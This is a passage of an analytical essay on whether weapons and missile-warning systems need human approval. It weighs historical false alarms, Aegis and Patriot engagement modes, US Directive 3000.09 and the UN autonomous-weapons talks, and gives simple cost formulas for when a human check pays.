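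The remaining argument is that human authorisation could prevent accidental wars. If two countries' automatic systems respond to each other, they may exchange fire before either government knows that anything has happened. Waiting for a person to decide gives a second radar time to report or a technician time to find a fault. In autumn 1979 Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, a White House security official, used this reasoning against a plan to launch American nuclear missiles on electronic warning of an attack. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, Odom wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would only hit "empty Soviet silos". He was arguing that a hasty launch could cause a catastrophe and would achieve little even if the warning was real.

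### What "meaningful human control" means

Campaigners usually call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Governments have never agreed on a definition. Most supporters use the phrase to mean that a person understands what a weapon will do in a particular place and time well enough to judge the attack, and has the time, information and authority to refuse or stop it.

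Meaningful control is different from human authorisation. An operator who approves a target with no way to check it has authorised the attack but has no meaningful control over it. A captain whose gun is on automatic may have meaningful control without approving any of its shots.

A 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI divided control into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment it operates in, and arrangements for a person to supervise it. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military education site Grounded Curiosity, argues that decisions made before a weapon is used cannot replace control during use, and that militaries may need to build and use weapons that operate at human speed. That would be a reasonable demand for a drone hunting vehicles, which can usually circle for another minute, but a Phalanx restricted to human speed would stop few missiles.

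Negotiators have also argued over the wording. The draft text for the UN talks in 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Human Rights Watch (2025) welcomed as related to its own phrase. US policy refers only to appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The difference matters because an officer can exercise judgement weeks before a weapon fires, whereas control suggests that someone can still affect what the weapon does.

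### How the proposed rules would treat missile defences

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The treaty would let other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, and would limit how long the weapons operate, over what area and how many times they fire. A person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off "to the maximum extent feasible". If that isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

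A Phalanx could continue to operate under these rules. The ICRC cites close-in guns and the active protection systems on armoured vehicles as evidence that armed forces already accept such limits, because their users can cancel or suspend an attack. This overstates the control that crews have over active protection systems, which fire too fast for anyone to cancel an individual shot.

Limiting a gun to military objects, such as missiles, also does not stop its software from mistaking an airliner for one. The ICRC acknowledges that something other than the intended target may trigger a strike. It also wants to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, which is practical for a ship in open water but awkward for Iron Dome, which exists to defend towns.

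Human Rights Watch would go further, with a treaty prohibiting weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. Its 2015 report with Harvard described Iron Dome and the Phalanx as "precursors" of fully autonomous weapons, which implies that the ban it sought would not have covered them. *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, likewise lists missile defences among existing systems with limited targets, areas and periods of operation. But a Phalanx whose operator has two seconds left to intervene might still count as fully autonomous under Human Rights Watch's 2012 test, which disregards token supervision.

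Among the major powers, the United States exempts many supervised defensive systems from its own special approval process. In 2022 China proposed banning only weapons that combine several features, including being impossible to stop once started. That ban would not cover a gun with an off switch. Russia sees no need for new law. None of these positions would rule out missile defence, so the dispute over a treaty is mostly about other weapons, especially those that attack people.

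### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members affirmed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and the UN General Assembly passed resolutions on them in 2023 and 2024. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026.

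At the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal. The US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law was sufficient.

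Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it.

The conference instead gave its expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Governments will not decide whether to make it binding until the group has drafted it. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree a clear and immediate mandate. Three days later, in *ICRC president*, a speech to the UN Security Council, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026) insisted that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control.

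A majority of countries could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, most countries were dissatisfied with the convention's 1980 rules on landmines, even after governments tightened them in 1996, and in 1997 they agreed a separate ban on anti-personnel mines. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could establish a standard, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

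### False warnings of a missile attack

The best evidence for pausing so that a person can authorise an action comes from nuclear warning systems, such as the one run by NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles and aircraft. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists five alarms between October 1979 and June 1980 that led to a "threat assessment conference", a call among senior officers to decide whether an attack was under way.

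On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* probably describes the same alarm. In that account, the Pentagon told Odom of a launch off the Oregon coast, and he later described wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

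At about 8:50 a.m. Colorado time on 9 November, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Someone had accidentally fed a training scenario into the live warning computer. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

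Raising the alarm threshold would not have prevented this error, because the scenario realistically depicted an attack. People exposed the error by checking an independent source of information, although a designer could have programmed the computer to make the same check. In a much-repeated story, President Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was about to wake Carter to report the attack, but Odom's notes from the time raise doubts about whether that call ever happened.

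The alarm of 15 March 1980 began when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The early path of one missile was consistent with an impact in the United States. The sensors had worked properly. To tell that the launch was harmless, officers needed either a few more minutes of flight or some knowledge of Soviet exercises.

At about 1:26 a.m. on 3 June, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. NORAD's own screens showed none. Bomber crews started their engines while officers compared the displays, whose numbers kept changing with no sensible pattern. The cause was a failing chip in a communications computer. The computer continually sent test messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles,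 and the chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June while engineers were testing the equipment. Some crews started their engines again, according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day. The memo places this alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference, although the GAO counts it as one. In 1985 testimony, the GAO said the chip cost 46 cents and the repairs and related improvements cost more than $16 million. It also said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

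The June alarms are weaker evidence for human judgement than they first appear, because a simple error check on each message could have rejected the false numbers before any officer saw them. NORAD later improved its error checking. The alarms are still a strong reason not to connect weapons directly to a single stream of warnings. The GAO expected that false launch reports could recur, since no system can allow for every exception.

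### What Stanislav Petrov's decision can show

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow when a satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and soon four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, before ground radar could have confirmed or contradicted it. Investigators later found that the satellite's sensor had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

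Petrov's main reason was that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The system was also new, and he did not trust it. The satellite's software lacked this kind of context, and a rough calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and that the system raised a false alarm one night in 1,000. The odds that an alarm was real would then be 1 to 100. If half of false alarms but only one in 100 real attacks would show so few missiles at first, the odds fall to 1 to 5,000.

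Petrov's reasoning could still have been wrong. A small first salvo might have been meant to destroy command centres before a larger one. Another officer might have reported the same signals as an attack. Leaders further up would still have decided whether to launch, but they would have had only minutes to overrule the report.

One good judgement also cannot show how reliable people are. One success in one trial establishes with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 5%. Adding the five American alarms makes six correct decisions out of six, which raises that lower bound to about 61%. Even this figure wrongly assumes that the six are a fair sample, since a wrong decision might have left nobody alive to record it.

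All six alarms were false, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have had the same perfect record. The cases show that people can catch false alarms that software passes on, but we can't infer from them whether the same people would have recognised a real attack in time.

The case for a human decision is nevertheless very strong for nuclear weapons, because a mistaken launch is about the worst error possible, and a country with missiles hidden in submarines can usually retaliate later. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not define control or include any means of verification. It also leaves governments free to automate the warning systems a leader would rely on, and the failure in each of the false alarms above was in the warning.

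### Hawaii's false missile alert

The strongest counterexample is an alarm that involved no sensor. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency ran an unannounced drill as the night shift handed over to the day shift. The supervisor played a recorded message that departed from the agency's script and included the words "This is not a drill". One warning officer treated the drill as real and clicked yes on the software's confirmation prompt.

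At 8:07 a.m., phones and broadcasters across Hawaii carried a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the official investigation by the US communications regulator, found that the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the phone and broadcast systems that had carried the warning. A missile from North Korea would have taken about 20 minutes to arrive.

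Governor David Ige learned of the mistake two minutes after the alert. His office did not send a cancellation until 17 minutes later, because he did not know the password to his Twitter account, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

The officer later told the newspaper that they had been "100 percent sure" the threat was real. FCC investigators could not interview the officer, and MPR News (2018) quotes one investigator saying that this kept them from fully evaluating the officer's account. Whatever the officer believed, a person wrongly approved and confirmed the action. An automatic system connected to working satellites would have sent no alert that morning.

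Defenders of human authorisation reply that the false alert happened because one person could send it alone. The FCC found that the agency had no procedure to stop a single person from sending a missile alert by mistake, and did not require a second officer to confirm it. TV Technology's *Human error, poor safeguards contribute to false missile alarm, FCC finds* reports that the other warning officers on duty recognised the drill. If one of them had needed to confirm the alert, it would probably not have gone out.

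After its false missile alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) said it had introduced a two-person rule for both tests and real warnings. If the second officer takes 30 seconds, that uses about a fortieth of a missile's flight time, which is a short delay to accept for avoiding a statewide panic.

This is a good reply about sending the alert, though two officers who hear the same misleading recording may both believe it. A call to the military command that tracks missiles would be a better check than a second officer in the same room. The reply is a weaker defence of the 38-minute delay in correcting the alert. Within a few minutes the staff knew that there was no missile, but they had no correction ready to send. The agency responded with more automation, adding a preset cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds.

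## The case for machine action within limits set beforehand

Hawaii's preset cancellation command allowed staff to decide in advance how to cancel an alert, which they had failed to work out under pressure. A middle view of protective systems applies the same idea to the response. People decide beforehand where, when and against what a system may act. The system then acts within those limits without further authorisation, but a person can still stop it.

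### Approving a rule instead of a shot

Suppose a captain expects fast sea-skimming missiles from the east. The captain might allow automatic fire between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. at any object that comes from the east, flies below 50 metres and faster than 600 metres per second, and is on course to hit the ship. The computer could fire at most two interceptors at each object. Any other firing would still need an officer's approval.

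An officer judging one such missile as it arrives might have 18 seconds. The captain can spend an hour on the rule beforehand, ask other ships what they plan to fire, and have a second officer look for mistakes. But the captain has less information, because there is no track to look at yet. Writing the rule in advance is therefore worthwhile only if the facts that distinguish friend from enemy are already available.

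The captain can foresee most of the cases this rule must exclude. No aircraft flies at 600 metres per second just above the waves, so the main thing to exclude is a friendly missile. A damaged friendly jet flying home low with a dead radio would not appear in any schedule, but it would be too slow for the rule, so the officer would have to decide whether to fire. If the captain lowered the rule's minimum speed to 200 metres per second to catch slower missiles, the rule would also cover the jet, and the captain would have approved a shot at a friendly pilot without considering it.

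### How Aegis and Patriot crews set the limits

Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, links a ship's radar to its computers and missile launchers. Crews write their limits as doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that the computer compares with every track. A statement can specify range, bearing, height, speed and IFF reply, and what the system should do when a track matches. The captain approves the statements and chooses which to switch on, so a ship can carry one set for the open ocean and another for a strait with heavy airline traffic overhead.

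Published accounts differ on the names of the modes, but they commonly list four for Aegis. Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted missile defence, has two main ones.

| System and mode | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Manual | Shows the tracks | Picks the target and orders each step |
| Aegis, Semi-Auto | Works out how to hit the target | Decides whether to fire |
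| Aegis, Auto SM | Carries out more of the steps before launch | Must still act before a missile leaves |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Fires at any track that matches an active statement | Can stop the engagement |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Ranks the threats and recommends shots | Approves each engagement |
| Patriot, automatic | Fires at tracks it has classified as threats | Can stop the engagement |

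Aegis's Auto SM mode still requires human authorisation to fire. Auto-Special is the only mode in which the crew supervises instead of authorising. The crew can also disable firing with a key-operated switch.

Besides the mode, a Patriot commander's settings include the weapons control status, which usually comes from a higher headquarters. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. A friendly jet with a broken IFF set is therefore much safer under "weapons tight" than under "weapons free", when it is a possible target.

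Commanders also draw corridors for friendly aircraft, list the places to defend, and decide whether a headquarters must approve each shot. They can set the mode by type of target, for example automatic against ballistic missiles, which descend much faster and more steeply than any airliner, and semi-automatic against aircraft.

The orders for stopping are just as specific. "Cease fire" prevents new shots at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" also requires the crew to destroy those missiles if they can. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second takes 20 seconds to reach a target 20 kilometres away, so a crew that spots its mistake at once has some time to destroy the missile. If the target is 3 kilometres away, the flight takes only 3 seconds, which leaves the crew almost no time to react.

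### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy on autonomous weapons broadly follows the middle view. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to build systems that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

The phrase's meaning depends mostly on the word "appropriate", which has no official definition. Just Security notes that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately vague because the right level of judgement varies with the setting. On that reading, a captain can exercise judgement by writing a doctrine statement, and a crew can do so by choosing a mode.

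Other parts of the directive are more concrete. An operator's display must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. Testers must try a weapon against enemies who adapt to it. Commanders may not use it in ways that its designers and testers did not intend. Officials must also minimise failures, which the directive defines as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job, and "never engaging targets" does not count as success. Like the cost rule, this definition balances unintended engagements against missed targets, but the directive gives no values for either error.

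The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they are used for "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The 2023 text extends this exemption to networked weapons that protect a base from some distance away. A further exemption covers the defence of deployed drones, which have no crew to protect. All of these weapons must still pass testing and legal review.

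Aegis and Patriot in their automatic modes easily fit the exemption. The orbital layer of Golden Dome probably does not, because a shield over a whole country, with interceptors in space, is hard to describe as local defence. In that case, its builders would need the full senior review unless the deputy secretary of defense waived it for urgent military need.

Critics have found the directive too permissive, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A Phalanx in automatic mode and a drone that hunts people can share most of their software, and much of the difference between them lies in the limits on their use, so the lack of such a prohibition is less serious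 than it sounds.

Secrecy is the more serious weakness, because the case for limits set beforehand depends on those limits being good, and outsiders cannot check whether they are. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through the senior review.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

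The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes supervision rather than approval of each action. It leaves open whether the update should keep the phrase about appropriate human judgement.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. American forces could also lose their bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident there. Enemies would therefore have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon had fielded in haste. Gallego asked six questions, including how the new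 text would prevent friendly fire and whether allies knew which autonomous weapons were on their soil.

The point about manipulation is the best of these because it applies to any fixed limit. An enemy who works out that a battery fires automatically at tracks above a certain speed can try to make a friendly or civilian aircraft appear to exceed it, perhaps by feeding false signals to the radar. The same trick may fool a person, but a person's response is harder to predict than that of a fixed rule.

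The 90 days ended on 3 September. In July, Just Security described the update as pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex by 3 September, so some of the new policy may never become public.

Congress has started to write its own limits. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A law would be harder to revise than a directive, which would guard against hasty changes but also make it harder to fix limits that turn out to be wrong.

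Companies have also tried to set limits. The AI developer Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon retaliated in February and March, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum now directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on. The operational reason is sound, since a crew under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission, but the rule also means that the government alone decides which limits its weapons have.

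### Who may order a shot at a drone over a US base

Two recent Pentagon memos on drones deal more with buying equipment than with firing it. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes an order, dated 28 September and released on 2 October, to speed up safety reviews, software approvals and permission to use radio frequencies. Hegseth then issued a corrected version, dated 5 November, that mostly changed which lawyers handle the paperwork. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), the corrected version tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force.

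Neither memo, as Vincent describes them, changes who may order an engagement. That authority comes from a policy Hegseth signed on 8 December 2025. A Defense Department fact sheet, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, gives the decision to "commanders on the ground". They may act beyond their base's fence line and treat unauthorised surveillance as a threat. According to the fact sheet, the department deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria".

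The law known as section 130i still lets the Pentagon act only against drones that threaten certain "covered" facilities, though Breaking Defense (2026) reports that service chiefs may now decide which facilities those are. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) notes that every US installation, including those not on the list, keeps the right to defend itself against a hostile act or clear hostile intent.

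This policy relies on the commander's judgement at the time and sets few limits centrally. That suits a single drone hovering over a runway, because the commander may have several minutes to find out whether it belongs to a spy or a hobbyist. It is poor guidance for an automatic gun, which needs exact limits. The policy gave commanders 60 days to write procedures for their own bases, so the important limits are set locally, and their quality presumably varies.

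The "risk of inaction" log is biased towards approval. Officials who delay have to report themselves, so their superiors see the consequences of a missed drone. Unless the Pentagon keeps an equally prominent record of approvals that led to a mistaken shot or a jammed airliner, officials will learn to fear only missed drones.

### When a check pays

Supporters of the middle view still have to decide which actions need a person's approval and which the machine can take under a rule set beforehand. The earlier formula for the value of giving a person time to review an action included the false alarms they would stop and the responses that delay would spoil, but it omitted the chance that they would dismiss a real threat.

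Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, r the share of false alarms that the person stops (the earlier q), m the share of real threats that the person wrongly dismisses, and d the added chance that a real threat succeeds because of the delay. As before, C_F is the harm from a false action and C_M the harm from a miss. For simplicity, assume that a prompt response always defeats a real threat.

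If the system acts on every alarm, it errs only on false ones, and the expected cost per alarm is

(1 − p) × C_F

If a person checks first, a fraction 1 − r of the false alarms still gets through, and a fraction m + d of the real threats now does its damage:

(1 − p) × (1 − r) × C_F + p × (m + d) × C_M

The check pays when the second cost is lower than the first. Subtracting the terms they share leaves

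(1 − p) × r × C_F > p × (m + d) × C_M

The left side is the harm from false actions that the person prevents, and the right side is the harm from real threats that the person lets through.

Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, a human reviewer stops 90% of false alarms, and missing a real threat is 1,000 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. Among 1,000 alarms, 990 are false and 10 are real, so the reviewer prevents 891 false actions. If mistaken dismissals and delays cause 5% of real threats to be missed, the average loss is half a threat, which is as bad as 500 false actions, and the review does more good than harm. If they cause 10% to be missed, the average loss is one threat, which is as bad as 1,000 false actions, and the review does more harm than good. The harm and benefit are equal when review causes about 8.9% of real threats to be missed.

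The break-even point falls quickly as p, the probability that an alarm is real, rises. With the same reviewer and costs, a check is justified if it loses up to 90% of real threats when p is 0.1%, but only up to 0.8% when p is 10%. At 0.1%, the cost rule is already close to ruling out any action, so even a check that loses most real threats can be justified, though this runs against common sense.

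This gives a commander both a way to choose a mode and a reason to change it. Suppose that a wrongful shootdown and a missed attack are equally bad, and that the officer stops 90% of wrongful shootdowns. When half the unidentified tracks are hostile, requiring the officer's approval is worthwhile if it causes fewer than 90% of real threats to be missed. When 99% are hostile, that limit falls to about 0.9%, which hardly any human check could meet against fast missiles.

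Nobody knows m and d precisely for a real crew, and exercises may make both look too low because the participants expect an attack. The formula still narrows the argument, because anyone who wants to require human approval for a given action has to believe that m + d is below the break-even point. A navy can at least try to measure that sum with target drones and a stopwatch.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

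The usual principle is to automate actions that people can undo and require human approval for those they cannot. Computers can track an object, sound a siren, point a camera or load a firing solution without approval, because a person can easily cancel any of these. Firing cannot be undone, so it needs a person's approval. The directive partly reflects this principle by exempting autonomous weapons from senior review if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

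A small change to the formula shows why the principle works. Suppose that the system acts at once and a person checks afterwards, cancelling the action if the alarm proves false. Let u be the share of C_F that people have already suffered by the time of the cancellation. A ten-minute lockdown instead of a full hour might make u about 0.2, or more if the fright is most of the harm. If the person judges equally well before and after, acting first is better than checking first when

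p × d × C_M > (1 − p) × r × u × C_F

Dismissed threats do not affect the comparison, because the person dismisses the same share of threats whether the machine acts first or waits. When an action is easier to undo, a smaller loss from waiting is enough to justify acting first. With the numbers above and u = 0.2, acting first is better if waiting would lose more than about 1.8% of real threats. With u = 0.02, as for a siren that stops after a few seconds, the threshold is about 0.2%.

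A later check achieves nothing when an action cannot be undone, so the choice is again between requiring approval beforehand and requiring none. Irreversibility makes approval more valuable but does not create time to obtain it, so the principle cannot be the whole rule. Shells fired by a Phalanx cannot be recalled, yet the gun has to fire without approval against a missile two seconds away, because d is close to 1.

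Actions also become harder to undo with time. An operator who jams a drone's radio link can switch the jammer off, but the drone may already have fallen into a car park. An airport can reopen its runway in a minute, but by then the diverted passengers may be three hours away. A system that takes many small reversible steps can also bring people close to an irreversible one, as when the false alarms of 1980 sent American bomber crews to start their engines. The crews could easily stand down, but if Soviet observers had seen the bombers preparing, the Americans could not have undone whatever the Soviets concluded.

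### Attacks too large to follow

An operator's power to stop the system is hardest to use during a massed attack. Suppose 40 tracks come within range of a ship in one minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to examine each. The operator can examine six, or 15%. The crew nominally supervises all 40 engagements, but the response to the other 34 is fully automatic. Seven operators could examine every track if they divided the tracks without overlap.

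Software can improve the odds of catching a mistake by first showing the operator the tracks that only just meet the limits. If two of the 40 tracks are friendly aircraft, a random choice gives each a 15% chance of being checked, while a good ranking could put both at the top of the list. The ranking fails if the software wrongly rates the friendly aircraft as clear threats, because they would then be at the bottom with the obvious missiles.

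A single off switch is not much use here either. A captain who sees the system about to fire on a friendly jet can halt everything, but with 38 missiles on the way, most captains would reasonably hesitate. The crew needs to be able to spare one track, one sector or one type of target while the rest of the defence continues. Patriot's hold-fire order for a single target and its separate modes for missiles and aircraft are useful for this reason.

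When 38 of 40 tracks are hostile, p is 95%. If both errors are equally bad and the operator catches 90% of mistakes, checking every track is worthwhile only if it causes the defence to miss fewer than 4.7% of the real missiles. In such a raid, even an attentive crew would do better to let the system fire, and it would matter little if they could not follow it. This example supports the middle view more than it supports requiring human approval.

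The danger comes after the attack, when the last missile has gone and only the two friendly aircraft remain. By then p has fallen to zero, but the system is still in automatic mode. A tired crew that has just watched it save the ship could easily fail to notice. The directive leaves commanders to judge when a saturation attack is over. It would be safer for the system to return to semi-automatic mode after a set time without a new hostile track, so that the crew would have to act to prolong automatic fire rather than to end it.

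### When the limits are wrong

Limits can be wrong from the start. Designers can choose criteria for a hostile missile that a friendly aircraft also meets, which was part of why Patriot batteries shot down allied jets in 2003. Limits can also go out of date. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. Under the directive, the formation is a specific target group that an operator has selected, so the drones are only semi-autonomous. But the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

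A tank driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 13 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 560 square kilometres. That circle may include a village, a column of refugees on tractors and another army's tanks. The commander approved an attack on one group in one place, and that approval no longer matches the situation.

Air-defence limits go out of date in the same way. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that something the captain did not foresee enters the area and meets the rule. The chance is about 4% over the four hours of the captain's night-time order, 21% over a day and 82% over a week. A time limit is therefore one of the easiest safeguards to apply, because it only requires someone to renew the order, and whoever renews it has to look at the flight schedules again.

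An error in a preset limit is harder to catch than an error in a single engagement. An officer who approves each engagement may misjudge one aircraft and get the next one right, but a bad rule will fail on every aircraft that meets it until someone changes it. The captain who wrote the rule is also the person least likely to see its flaw. A crew can look for flaws by running a new rule against recorded traffic with the weapons disconnected and counting the harmless tracks that match. If none of 3,000 harmless tracks matches, the crew can be 95% confident that the rule would match fewer than one in 1,000, at least for traffic like the recording.

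Commanders can also limit the damage from errors by requiring a system to get renewed permission after its first engagement, so that it can make at most one mistake before a person reviews the situation. This limit is sensible in peacetime, when an attack is unlikely and a wrongful shootdown would be a disaster. In a massed attack, the delay could be fatal to the defenders, so someone has to decide when fighting has begun and lift the limit.

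Missed threats are less visible than false alarms. A speed limit that keeps a gun from firing at light aircraft will also keep it from firing at a propeller-driven attack drone, which may fly at only 50 metres per second. The middle view is reasonable for a single drone. If the drone is detected 10 kilometres away, it takes more than three minutes to arrive, so the system can refer it to an officer, who has time to identify it. If 60 such drones arrive together, the officer has about three seconds for each, and the commander must either extend the automatic rule to objects that fly like light aircraft or accept that some of the drones will get through.

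## The case that human approval is a weak safeguard

An officer with three minutes to study a slow drone can still approve the wrong shot. Critics of human approval argue that people who check a machine catch far fewer of its mistakes than designers expect, so the check is much less useful than it looks. In the earlier example, where an alarm has a 1% chance of being real and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false action, a reviewer who stops 90% of false actions does more good than harm only if they miss less than 8.9% of real threats. If the reviewer stops only 35% of false actions, that limit falls to about 3.5%.

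### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The argument was first made about industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over when it fails, which is usually when the job is hardest.

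Human approval is a weaker safeguard during long, quiet watches because attention fades. Bainbridge cited the wartime psychologist Norman Mackworth for the claim that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer tick round a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. That is a serious decline, but "impossible" is too strong, since the volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps. Air-defence crews may do worse, because they may wait months for a real attack, while the pointer jumped about two dozen times an hour.

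Operators also lose skills they do not use and lack a current picture of events. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must intervene within seconds cannot prepare this way.

Engineers often install a computer because it can weigh more information, faster, than a person can. Her most damaging point is that the operator therefore cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the related point that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for.

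Bainbridge offered few numbers, and her examples came from factories and aircraft. She wanted a reliable automatic response, rather than human control, for failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

### Patriot crews on watch

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army against relying on the missile system's automatic mode. After Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

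In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces part of the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space, in a war where almost any risk was acceptable. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, where the same kind of software handles ambiguous objects badly. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking over completely.

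The Army weakened the human check after the 1991 Gulf War. It grew confident in the automatic mode, used less experienced crews and cut their training. Instructors drilled crews in fixed procedures and taught them to trust the system. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode. Military rules required "positive human control", but in his experience officials considered this satisfied if there was a "warm body" at the console.

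This is first-hand evidence from an expert who predicted the failure, but it is one person's account of one weapon, and Hawley gives no figure for how often crews caught the system's mistakes. He thinks automatic fire is necessary against a mass of ballistic missiles, and he warns that crews who trust the software too little can also fail, by holding it back when it should fire.

### Control in name only

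Bode and Watts (2021) extend the criticism to air defence generally in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems and examined four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They argue that operators have moved over several decades from controlling weapons to supervising them, and that governments have come to treat this reduced role as normal without openly deciding that it was enough.

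They set three conditions for meaningful control besides the power to abort. Operators must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about what is happening around them, and be able to question the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it. A few seconds is rarely enough time for this. Russia's Tor, a short-range missile system, can reportedly launch eight seconds after identifying a target, and a Patriot operator in automatic mode has only a few seconds to veto a shot.

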